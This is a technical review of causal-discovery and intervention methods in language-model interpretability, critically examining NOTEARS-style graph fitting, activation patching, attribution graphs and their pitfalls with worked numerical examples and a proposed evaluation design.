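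The experimenter also knows every random number and can compare it with the other units. In the three-unit network, N₁ is uncorrelated with h₂, so h₁ does not affect h₂. Raising N₁ by a small amount lowers z by the same amount whenever the ReLU is active, so h₁ affects z with weight −1. N₃ is uncorrelated with both h₁ and h₂, so z affects neither. This is a randomised experiment on every unit at once, so it reveals the directions without a direction test, even if the analyst has not recorded the inputs.

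## Published attempts to learn causal graphs over features

Interpretability researchers are interested in observational methods mainly because they take less computation than interventions. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries with 32,768 latents per layer for GPT-2 Small, so about 1.07 billion arrows are possible between two neighbouring layers. That is too many to test each with its own intervention, and even gradient approximations need extra passes through the network for every input. Recording activations takes one pass per input, after which an analyst can fit a graph over all the features at once. The recordings also come from the network's normal operation, whereas an intervention may create a state that never occurred in training.

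Yin and colleagues link features in successive layers. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) links features within a single layer. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) links features at the same or successive tokens. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) looks for the parts of a story in a model's final hidden states.

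| Paper | Assumed noise | What an arrow means | Where its direction comes from | Check on language-model arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meherab and colleagues | Not specified | One concept drives another during reasoning | Least-squares fit without cycles | Zeroing a feature in the fitted model |
| Song and colleagues | Independent for every latent and token | One concept influences another, now or later | Token order, or the fit within a token | Familiar patterns in text |
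| Chen and colleagues | Independent, at most one term Gaussian | One part of a story leads to another | Independence of residuals | Common sense about stories |
| Yin and colleagues | None; the residual is approximation error | One component influences a later one | The network's order of computation | Circuits known in advance |

### How variable scale can determine an arrow

Meherab and colleagues use a method based on NOTEARS, which turns the search for a graph into a single numerical optimisation. It gives every ordered pair of variables a weight, collects the weights in a matrix W, and minimises

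‖X − XW‖² + λ·(sum of the absolute weights), subject to tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0,

where X contains the data and d is the number of variables. W∘W squares each weight. The trace then adds up products of squared weights around every closed loop, plus d. These products cannot cancel because none is negative, so the constraint holds only if the graph has no cycles.

The first term is a sum of squared prediction errors, and it depends on the variables' units. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, show the consequence for two variables A and B. A variable with no cause in the graph contributes its whole variance to the error. A variable with a cause contributes only the share 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. The totals are therefore

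- Var A + (1 − ρ²)·Var B for A → B;
- Var B + (1 − ρ²)·Var A for B → A.

The first total minus the second is ρ²(Var A − Var B). Least squares therefore always draws the arrow from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one, whichever is the cause.

The arrow changes easily in the pair X = E_X and Y = X + E_Y, where the noise terms are independent with variance 1 and the squared correlation ρ² is 1/2.

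| Units | Error for X → Y | Error for Y → X | Arrow chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1/2 = 2.5 | X → Y |
| X multiplied by 10 | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | Y → X |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 | 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 | Tie |

If all noise terms have the same variance, the first answer is not due to chance, because an earlier theorem by Peters and Bühlmann guarantees that the graph of a linear Gaussian model is then identifiable. But any unknown change of units breaks this condition.

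Simulated benchmarks tend to favour these methods. Variables late in the causal order usually have larger variance because they accumulate it from everything upstream. In Reisach and colleagues' simulated linear graphs, more than 94% of directed paths, on average, ran from a variable with smaller variance to one with larger variance. A simple baseline that sorts variables by variance and then runs sparse regressions matched NOTEARS. On data rescaled to equal variance, NOTEARS recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) reports that performance can also fall sharply when a simulation reverses the variance pattern.

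The scale of a sparse autoencoder's latent is partly a matter of convention, as a short derivation shows. The autoencoder uses each coefficient fₖ only in the product fₖvₖ, so tripling fₖ and dividing vₖ by 3 changes nothing in the reconstruction. Suppose that one latent equals 1 on 4% of inputs and another equals 1 on 16%, including all of that 4%. For uncentred data and a model without a constant term, mean squares replace variances. The mean squares are 0.04 and 0.16, and the mean product is 0.04. Ignoring the penalty on weights, the total errors are

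- 0.20 − 0.04²/0.04 = 0.16 for rare → common;
- 0.20 − 0.04²/0.16 = 0.19 for common → rare.

Before rescaling, the fit selects rare → common. Tripling the rare latent raises its mean square to 0.36 and the mean product of the two latents to 0.12. The error is then 0.52 − 0.04 = 0.48 for rare → common and 0.52 − 0.09 = 0.43 for common → rare, so the arrow reverses although the autoencoder's output is the same for every input.

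### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab and colleagues want to know which features interact during multi-step reasoning, and in what order. They record the residual stream at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and average it over the tokens of each prompt. A TopK autoencoder with 256 latents keeps exactly 13 of them active per prompt. The 64 most frequently active latents become the nodes of a linear model,

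C ≈ CW,

where each row of C contains the latents' values for one prompt. They fit W by least squares with penalties on large weights and on cycles. They attribute the penalty on cycles to DAGMA, a successor of NOTEARS, but the formula they give is the NOTEARS one.

Meherab and colleagues fit a separate graph to 300 examples from each of three question-answering data sets, and evaluate each graph on the same examples. The graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows. To compute a "Causal Fidelity Score", they take 20 features with many outgoing arrows and 20 random features, measure the effect of setting each to zero, and average the ratio of the two effects. The score is 5.65 when features are chosen using the graphs, 3.38 using the variance of their activations, 2.48 using the size of their activations, and 1.03 when they are chosen at random.

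These effects are effects in the fitted model, not in GPT-2. In the paper's definition, the effect of feature i is the average change in the columns of CW for the features downstream of i when cᵢ = 0. Write cₙᵢ for the value of feature i in example n. The fitted value of feature j in that example is the sum of cₙₖWₖⱼ over all features k, so removing feature i changes it by cₙᵢWᵢⱼ. Adding up the absolute changes over the examples and averaging over the downstream features gives

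Δᵢ = (total activation of feature i) × (average size of its outgoing weights).

GPT-2 never runs with the feature removed. A feature with a total activation of 100 and outgoing arrows weighted 0.2 and 0.4 has a calculated effect of 30, whether or not those arrows correspond to anything in the network, so arrows fitted in the wrong direction could score just as well.

The score also depends on how the arrows are distributed. Each ratio is capped at 10, and Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap because random nodes often have no outgoing arrows. If half of the random nodes had none, the other half would need an average ratio of only 1.3 to produce a score of 10/2 + 1.3/2 = 5.65. But the baseline of 1.03 would then be hard to explain, because a quarter of the comparisons between two random nodes would compare a node that has arrows with one that has none, and these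 alone would contribute 10/4 = 2.5.

Removing the penalty on cycles lowered the score to 4.2. Meherab and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. But the penalty can raise the score by producing more ratios at the cap, because an acyclic graph must contain at least one node without outgoing arrows, while a graph with cycles may have none.

A more basic problem is that all 64 features come from a single layer. Within one forward pass, values in the residual stream after block 12 cannot affect each other, even across tokens, because attention in that block takes its input from block 11. If an arrow means that changing one feature inside GPT-2 changes another, the correct graph over these features has no arrows. The fitted arrows can still summarise which concepts tend to occur together in the prompts, but the fidelity score cannot show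 whether they represent causes in the world.

### Relations within and between tokens

Song and colleagues learn the features and the graph together. They treat the activation vector at token t as a linear mixture of latents zₜ,ᵢ that follow

zₜ,ᵢ = Σ B(τ)ᵢⱼ·zₜ₋τ,ⱼ + Σ Mᵢⱼ·zₜ,ⱼ + εₜ,ᵢ.

The first sum covers influences from earlier tokens, and the second covers those between latents at the same token. The noise terms are independent across latents and tokens. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, sparse matrices B and M, and residuals that fit independent Laplace noise.

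Their identifiability result, which builds on earlier work, has four main conditions:

- The latents have a smooth density that is positive everywhere.
- Different values of the past change the distribution of the latents in sufficiently many different ways.
- The latents are sparsely connected, so that no latent has a neighbour linked to all its other neighbours.
- Two latents linked at the same token do not have identical causes at earlier tokens.

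The first three conditions determine the latents up to order and scale, and the fourth determines the graph. In a linear model, the second condition excludes purely Gaussian noise, as LiNGAM does. The first condition excludes the Laplace noise that Song and colleagues use in their simulations, because its density has a sharp peak. The method may still work with Laplace noise, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

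A language model fits the assumption of independent noise poorly, for a slightly different reason than a network with a fixed input. Each new token adds information that the earlier tokens don't determine, but every latent at that position is a function of the same new token. The latents' noise terms can be independent only if the attributes they respond to vary independently from one token to the next.

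On simulated data with three latents, the method recovered both matrices closely. For this simulation, Song and colleagues forced M to be lower-triangular, so same-token arrows could run only from a lower-numbered latent to a higher-numbered one. This rules out cycles but does not give the method the true causal order, because the method also decides how to number the latents. With 128 to 1,024 latents, the recovered latents had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. A competing nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions.

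A partly controlled test on a real model used texts with known patterns, such as legal documents in which "APPEALS" comes before "AFFIRMED". The test measured the coefficient linking the two relevant latents, divided by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The table compares the result with that of a regression on the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

| Text | Sparse autoencoder with regression | Song and colleagues |
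|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 0.54 | 19.95 |
| XML files | 0.94 | 8.63 |
| Emails | 0.74 | 2.66 |

The method clearly gives these relations more weight than the baseline does. But the ratio also rises with sparsity, which the method's training encourages. If one coefficient in 400 were 1 and the rest were 0, the standard deviation would be about 0.05, and every nonzero coefficient would have a ratio of about 20. With 3,072 latents, more than 23,000 coefficients would have that ratio. The order of the tokens settles the direction of these arrows.

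Song and colleagues then trained the model on activations from Pythia-160M for 50 million tokens of text, allowing influences from up to 20 tokens back. Nationality adjectives such as "Japanese" influence the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81, and words such as "senate" influence formal verbs such as "deny", with a coefficient of 0.99. Relations within the same token are weaker, such as the arrow from a month to a full date, which has a coefficient of 0.02. The main examples use 3,072 latents, but the activation vector has 768 dimensions. Before any filtering, a linear encoder of that size creates at least 2,304 exact linear relations among the latents, so they cannot each have independent noise.

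The three same-token relations in the paper's main table all run from a higher-numbered latent to a lower-numbered one. The constraint in the simulation allows only the opposite direction, so either the constraint was different for these results or the table lists the arrows backwards.

The evidence for the relations in Pythia is that they agree with familiar patterns of language, not that changing one latent changes another. A derivation shows how an arrow between tokens can be false inside the network. Let Sₜ be 1 if token t is "appeals" and 0 otherwise, independently for each t. In one layer, let latent A respond to the current token and latent B to the previous one, which attention has fetched from the layer below:

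Aₜ = Sₜ, Bₜ = Sₜ₋₁.

Then Bₜ = Aₜ₋₁ exactly, and a model of this kind will include an arrow from Aₜ₋₁ to Bₜ, meaning that A influences B one token later. But setting Aₜ₋₁ to 0 leaves Bₜ unchanged, because B gets its information from the layer below. All of Song and colleagues' latents come from the same layer, so for a fixed text, their arrows can describe how concepts follow one another in writing, but not how one latent acts on another.

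### The order of a story

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, CREATOR, is much closer to LiNGAM. It assumes that a few hidden variables follow a linear model with independent noise, and that the recorded data are linear mixtures of them. A single data set of this kind does not determine the graph, so they use several, called environments. The strength of the arrows must vary enough between environments, while the graph and the mixing stay the same. They need at least as many environments as hidden variables.

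CREATOR searches for a weighted sum of the recorded values that is independent of the residuals left after regressing those values on it. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, only the noise of a variable without causes has this property. The algorithm removes that variable's influence and repeats the search, as DirectLiNGAM does with recorded variables. It then uses differences between environments to delete unnecessary arrows from the graph. Even with unlimited data, a recovered variable may be mixed with some of its direct causes.

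To apply this to language models, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write 900 short stories in each of three styles: news, fairy tales and plain text. Each story has a background, a condition and an ending. They gave the stories to six language models, used random projection to reduce the last hidden states to 30 numbers, and searched for three hidden variables. Based on common sense, they expected the background to influence the condition and the ending, and the condition to influence the ending.

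CREATOR found 15 of the 18 expected arrows across the six models and the full graph for three of them. LiNGCReL, an earlier method with stricter assumptions about noise, found 8 arrows and one full graph. A method that always drew all three arrows but chose the causal order at random would match the full graph for a given model one time in six, and for at least three of six independent models about 6% of the time. The six models all processed the same stories, so they are not independent, and the result is weaker evidence than that percentage suggests. The expected graph has an arrow between every pair, so the comparison does not test whether CREATOR would correctly leave one out.

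Chen and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. Its causal arrows concern the content of stories. They did not change a hidden variable inside a model to see whether the others changed, but they suggest such interventions as a future way to evaluate methods like theirs.

### Supplying the order in advance

Yin and colleagues take causal direction from the network's architecture instead of inferring it from data. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts each component from components that the network computes earlier, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. They say that causal sufficiency and independent noise hold only approximately at best, and they do not rely on identifiability theorems. The scale of the variables cannot reverse an arrow, because every arrow must run from an earlier component to a later one.

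The three-unit network from the previous section shows how much this helps. Regressing z on h₁ and h₂ gives z = h₂ − h₁, which is what the network computes. The false arrow from h₁ to h₂ cannot appear because both units are in the same layer. However, the order does not determine which earlier components act directly. If the analyst also records the inputs, z = x₂ fits just as well and needs only one coefficient of size 1 instead of two. The penalty therefore replaces the two real arrows into z with a false one from x₂. Rescaling the predictors to equal length, as Yin and colleagues do, makes no difference here.

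Comparing a graph with a network's wiring depends on what counts as an arrow. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that intervening on single neurons reveals links to all downstream neurons, which only reproduces the architecture. Yin and colleagues use InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to contain known, sparse circuits. They compare CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to approximate interventions, and with a more accurate version called EAP-ig. The table gives average errors over 16 synthetic circuits, and the runtimes also include a circuit for a language task. The last row is calculated from the number of arrows in each true circuit.

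| Method | False arrows | Missed arrows | True arrows found | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 30% | 33.7 s |
| EAP-ig | 0.54 | 1.65 | 49% | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 40% | 16.3 s |
| Graph with no arrows | 0 | 3.31 | 0% | – |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as the methods that use interventions, and faster. But all three methods miss more than half of the true arrows on average, and a graph with no arrows has only about one more error per circuit than CircuitLasso's graph. The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of success for small circuits. Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)* is a protocol for applying NOTEARS and PC to attention heads and MLPs. Under this protocol, fewer than five errors counts as recovery of the circuit, a standard that an empty graph would meet on 13 of the 16 circuits. The protocol's program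 for PC has not been written yet, and the page gives no results for NOTEARS.

Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to autoencoder latents in GPT-2 Small, using 8,551 sentences. Some concepts persist across layers, such as a feature for words ending in "-self". An arrow from "hunger/thirst" in layer 9 to "ate/eat" in layer 10 looks like a cause and its effect. Yin and colleagues say another arrow, from a feature for eating in layer 8 to "hunger/thirst" in layer 9, appears anti-causal. That arrow is backwards only as a claim about people, because a network can use a word for eating to compute a feature for hunger. They attribute a link between "hunger/thirst" and "-self" to words that often occur together in the data.

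They tested CircuitLasso on the profession classifier that Marks and colleagues had improved by removing irrelevant features. With Pythia-70M, it reached 75.8% on the group with the lowest accuracy, almost the same as Marks and colleagues' method, and took 36.5 seconds instead of 257.6. This is good evidence that a regression can find features worth removing, but it is little evidence about causal arrows between features, because the experiment ranked the latents of a single layer by how well they predicted the label.

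### Circuits with known wiring

Neuroscientists have long faced a similar problem, and some have tested their methods on systems whose wiring they already know. A common method is Granger causality, which tests whether the past of X improves a prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past provides. An arrow in the resulting graph means better prediction, and its direction comes from time order. The method can fail on latents like A and B above, where the past of A predicts B perfectly although both only respond to the same tokens at different delays.

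*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* applied Granger causality to signals from regions of a chip running video games. Like a trained network, a digital chip has no internal noise. The analysis correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator and that the decoders affect the status bits. It also wrongly inferred communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and for one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

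Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, found similar problems in a small biological circuit, a crab's pyloric network, whose connections are known. In recordings from the network, Granger causality indicated a link with no anatomical counterpart, which they attribute to the circuit's strong rhythm. In computer models of the circuit, the strength of a synapse had no direct relationship to its Granger causality, because the measure combines the synapse's contribution with the properties of the receiving neuron.

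Results on simulated neurons are more encouraging. In *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics*, Lu, Tabassum and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to forecast simulated neural activity and used their attention weights to infer connections between the neurons. This worked at least as well as the most popular form of Granger analysis. They expect real recordings to be harder, partly because of unobserved influences.

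However, a method can sometimes recover connections even when some neurons are unrecorded. *Maximum Caliber Infers Effective Coupling and Response from Spiking Networks* (2024) simulated five fully connected neurons and recorded only three. Its method still recovered the weights and signs of the connections among those three when the unrecorded neurons' connections were half as strong as the observed ones. In a transformer layer, by contrast, the unrecorded units usually far outnumber the recorded ones and may have equally strong connections.

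*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* examines models that estimate both the coupling between recorded neurons and the influence of outside stimuli. Common ways of fitting these models typically produce systematic errors. The paper attributes these errors partly to non-identifiability, meaning that different combinations of coupling and stimulus influence can explain the same recordings. Choosing which parameters to include, and only then estimating their size, reduces the errors.

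## What interventions show, and whether they can check a direction test

Interventions can check a direction test, because rerunning a network with one value changed shows whether that value affects another. The order of computation determines which way any effect runs, so the doubts about interventions are whether an effect is part of the network's normal operation and how large it is. An experimenter can create an effect by forcing the network into an unusual state, or miss one because other units compensate for the change.

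### Ablation, patching and gradients

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting the unit to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces the unit's value with the one it takes on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example. An experimenter runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are.

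Marks and colleagues measure this with the indirect effect. If m is a score for the output and a is the value of a node, then

indirect effect = m(first input, with a set to its value on the second input) − m(first input).

In their example, the inputs are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A large positive effect means that the node's plural value makes "are" much more likely relative to "is".

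The size and even the sign of an effect depend on the replacement value. Suppose a unit adds its value directly to m, and this value is 2 on the current input, 1.5 on average and 3 on another input. Setting the unit to zero lowers m by 2, setting it to its average lowers m by 0.5, and patching in its value from the other input raises m by 1.

An exact effect needs a separate run for every node. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, using

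estimate = (slope of m with respect to a) × (change in a).

This estimate is accurate if m is nearly linear in a between the two values. Take m = ReLU(a − 1). If a falls from 2 to 0, m falls by 1, but the slope at a = 2 is 1, so the estimate is −2. If a rises from 0 to 2, m rises by 1, but the slope at a = 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Integrated gradients correct both errors by averaging the slope over the path between the two values. The average here is 1/2, which gives −1 and +1. Marks and colleagues use ten points on the path. They found the simpler estimate accurate for most nodes but too low in the earliest layers.

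### How effects become edges

To build a sparse feature circuit, Marks and colleagues treat autoencoder latents and reconstruction errors as nodes, and keep those whose estimated effect on m exceeds a threshold. They then estimate how much of a node's effect on m passes through each later node. In the simplest case, this is the change in the earlier node, times the slope of the later node with respect to it, times the slope of m with respect to the later node. They keep the edges whose estimates exceed a second threshold. Every edge points from the earlier node to the later one in the order of computation.

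Higher thresholds make a circuit easier to read but leave more out. For one grammatical task, Marks and colleagues chose a threshold high enough to leave 86 nodes, which they could label by hand, but the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

An attribution graph describes a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues replace the network's MLPs with a transcoder, a model trained to predict an MLP's output from its input through sparse features. With the attention patterns held fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and these contributions are the graph's edges.

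The edges therefore describe the replacement model, which may differ from the original. For three open models, *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that replacement changed accuracy by at most 4.7 percentage points, and by 1.8 on average, but two models can compute the same answer differently. Analysts also prune these graphs to a chosen share of total influence, so an edge may be missing only because it was too weak for the chosen threshold. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.7 in one set of experiments and 0.4 in two others.

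### The claim that an experiment supports

An intervention identifies the effect of a specific change on a chosen set of inputs, relative to a chosen baseline. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that ablation and patching support claims about how an edit changes a measure of behaviour over a set of prompts. They also argue that claims about what would have happened on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. For a single unit in an open network, an experimenter can often avoid this problem by running the missing intervention on the same prompt. This is harder for a concept whose location in the network is unknown.

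*Certified Interventional Fidelity* defines each score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. One experiment compressed a 512-unit layer of an image classifier to 256 units, then swapped internal values between images in both versions. The two versions agreed on 98.4% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Whether the compressed layer is a good explanation of the original therefore depends on how many units are swapped.

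The paper also provides confidence intervals that remain valid even if a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look convincing. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, restoring the heads' normal values recovered an estimated 97.2% of the behaviour. It took 102 trials to establish that recovery was above 90% using intervals that adapt to the data's variance, and 1,875 using simpler ones. A researcher who scans K components and reports the best should divide the permitted error rate by K. These guarantees apply only to the estimate of an average and don't show whether the proposed explanation captures the right causal structure.

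### Combinations of values that never occur

Patching in a value that a unit normally takes can still put the network in a state that no input produces. In the three-unit network from an earlier section, h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₁ + x₂ and z = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), and h₂ is never below h₁. For x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.5, z is 0.5. If an experimenter patches in h₁ = 0.9 from another input, h₂ remains 0.8 and z becomes ReLU(−0.1) = 0. The arrow from h₁ to z is real, but the experiment has tested a part of the function that the network doesn't use, because the ReLU's input is never negative in normal operation.

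Patching along a learned direction carries a greater risk. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always 0. Let x = 1, and patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 using values from an input of 3. The patch adds half of the difference in h₁ to each of the first two units, so h changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3, even though the patch did not change the third unit, which normally carries the signal. The output changed because the patch used variation in the first unit to make the second unit nonzero.

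The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". To do this, it uses information about which name came first. The researchers trained a direction in the layer-8 MLP so that patching it would change this information, then measured how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Patching along the direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, reducing the preference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it.

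Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the small network, where rotating the hidden layer gives the "illusory" direction the role of the third unit. In a real transformer, they say, the rotation would have to combine different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

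*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a test that does not depend on settling this dispute. It compares the effect of the learned patch with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In the small network, if the first two units are treated as one component, patching both gives h = (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so the component has no effect. Patching only the learned direction raises the output by 2, and patching only the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 2.

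Such excesses are common. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 places in six small models where patching the whole state had no clear effect. A direction trained with the usual objective, which rewards larger effects, had a clear effect at 4,300 of them. The excess largely disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state. Even the residual-stream direction of Makelov and colleagues has some excess, because it reduced the preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole residual stream. This excess shouldn't count as evidence for or against the direction.

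### Overlapping directions

Adding one feature to an activation vector also changes the readings of others. Suppose two dictionary vectors v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and dot product 0.6, and an analyst reads each feature as the dot product of its vector with the activation. Adding v₁ raises the first reading by 1 and the second by 0.6. Adding v₂ raises the first reading by 0.6, so the experiment appears to show influence in both directions. The overlap between the vectors produces both 0.6 increases, even though neither feature causes the other.

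Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive a bound on the resulting errors that grows with the sum of squared overlaps between features. Large dictionaries cannot avoid all overlap. The paper cites a result implying that, for d unit vectors in m dimensions, each vector's squared overlaps with the others sum to at least d/m − 1 on average. For 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, that is about 27, although a typical overlap could still be only about 0.02.

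Miller and colleagues trained autoencoders with a penalty on overlap, inserted them halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around them. They then replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another in arithmetic problems, testing 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, with no significant change in arithmetic accuracy.

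The evidence that the interventions left other features undisturbed is weaker. The overlap between the original text and the text after intervention rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 with the strongest penalty, and it was lower with the two weaker penalties than with none. The fine-tuning also changed the network, so the results don't show that interventions on the original features can be isolated.

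### Compensation after an ablation

Ablating one component can cause others to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* reports that ablating one attention layer increased the effect of another. It then asks which layer is responsible for the output, the one that has the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates.

A derivation shows how this can mislead an experimenter. For positive x, let

a = x, b = ReLU(x − a), y = a + b.

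Normally b is 0 and a supplies all of y. If an experimenter sets a to 0, b rises to x and y does not change, so ablation suggests that a has no effect on y. But raising a by 1 leaves b at 0 and raises y by 1. The causal graph also has an arrow from a to b, but no direction test could find it from normal recordings, because b never varies in them.

Normalisation can compensate for an ablation without any backup unit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation can respond to the ablation. Suppose this step only divides a vector by its length, and the first coordinate is the score for a word. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and gives a score of 0.6. Removing a head's contribution of (1, 1) leaves (2, 3), which has length 3.61 and gives a score of 0.555. The score drops by 0.045, but it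 would have dropped by 0.2 if the length had stayed at 5. In the real models, the amount of compensation is noisy, so it is hard to correct for with a single number.

### Whether single features are necessary

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested latents that respond to one word. They subtracted a latent's contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the model's score for that word. As controls, they used latents from the same autoencoder with a similar average activation. Subtracting the word's latent lowered the score significantly more than subtracting the controls in 178 of 208 layers, after correction for the number of tests.

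A latent counts as "necessary" here if removing it lowers the score, even if the model can still produce the word. For common nouns and similar words, the largest category, removal changed the score by an average of −0.063, which multiplies the odds of the word by about 0.94. Only 13% of these latents changed the score by more than 0.1.

The result also depends on the autoencoder. In Gemma 3 1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one family of autoencoders and 18 of 25 with another. With a third family, used on two larger models, the word's rank in predictions read directly from the same layer stayed similar after 96–98% of ablations. A failed ablation may therefore reflect redundancy in the dictionary as well as in the network. This is a further problem besides the instability of dictionaries across seeds.

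### Attribution graphs under small changes

Attribution graphs are least reliable when autoencoders select a fixed number of latents. Li found that zeroing one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. The usual graph holds this selection fixed. For one pair of layers, its median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Applying the selection rule again after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.121. With ReLU autoencoders, which have no fixed number of active latents, the usual graph's error was 0.075.

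Better predictions of the latents did not lead to better predictions of behaviour. On a verb-agreement task, the improved method's error for the model's output was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Rerunning the network was also faster than the improved method, taking 2.93 milliseconds instead of 10.3 for 48 interventions on a graphics processor. An experimenter with only a few hundred pairs to check has little reason to rely on approximations.

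Other changes can undermine a graph. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits a single fact in a model, keeps the old transcoder, and tests the resulting graphs. A score for how much of the computation runs through features instead of error nodes fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact. A less strict score fell by only 0.06 on those prompts, and neither score changed much on prompts about other facts.

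A small graph can be sufficient for a prediction without being robust. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into small subcomponents. Six of them were enough to predict "his" after "The prince lost", but this graph failed when the masks on the other subcomponents were chosen adversarially. With only these six, the model also predicted "his" for a similar prompt about a princess, so the graph left out whatever makes the answer depend on the noun.

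### Unstated assumptions

Researchers usually have to infer which of these problems a paper has ruled out. None of the 10 papers Lin and Liu audited had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports a causal claim. For activation patching, these include that the patched components account for all causal pathways, the patch activates no dormant pathway, and the score measures the right behaviour.

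The count somewhat overstates the lack of discussion, because six of the 10 papers discussed their assumptions in part. Since this sample was small and hand-picked, Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no section dedicated to assumptions. But these coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found such a section. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

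One reply is that interpretability is engineering and need not meet the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu answer that their proposal applies only to papers that make causal claims. Another reply is that required sections would become boilerplate. Lin and Liu take this concern seriously and suggest that reviewers look for specific assumptions and results that would count against them. Joshi and colleagues also partly defend interventions, arguing that interventions can support a claim about average effects even if they cannot establish a unique explanation.

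An experimenter can check a direction test by finding out whether changing one recorded unit changes another, without a complete account of the behaviour. Unusual states, overlap and compensation can still add or remove arrows, so the check needs controls for them.

### A design for scoring direction tests

None of the published attempts in the previous section compared inferred directions with interventions on pairs of units in a language model. The fidelity score of Causal Concept Graphs, for example, used only the fitted model. The design below is a proposal for making that comparison.

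The experimenter first runs the trial on neurons, then repeats it on latents from several dictionaries. Each text supplies one token position. The experimenter applies the direction test to half of the texts, with the variables in random order, rescaled to equal variance and without layer labels, and uses the other half for interventions. Pre-activations and activations need separate trials because rectifying an output can reverse the result.

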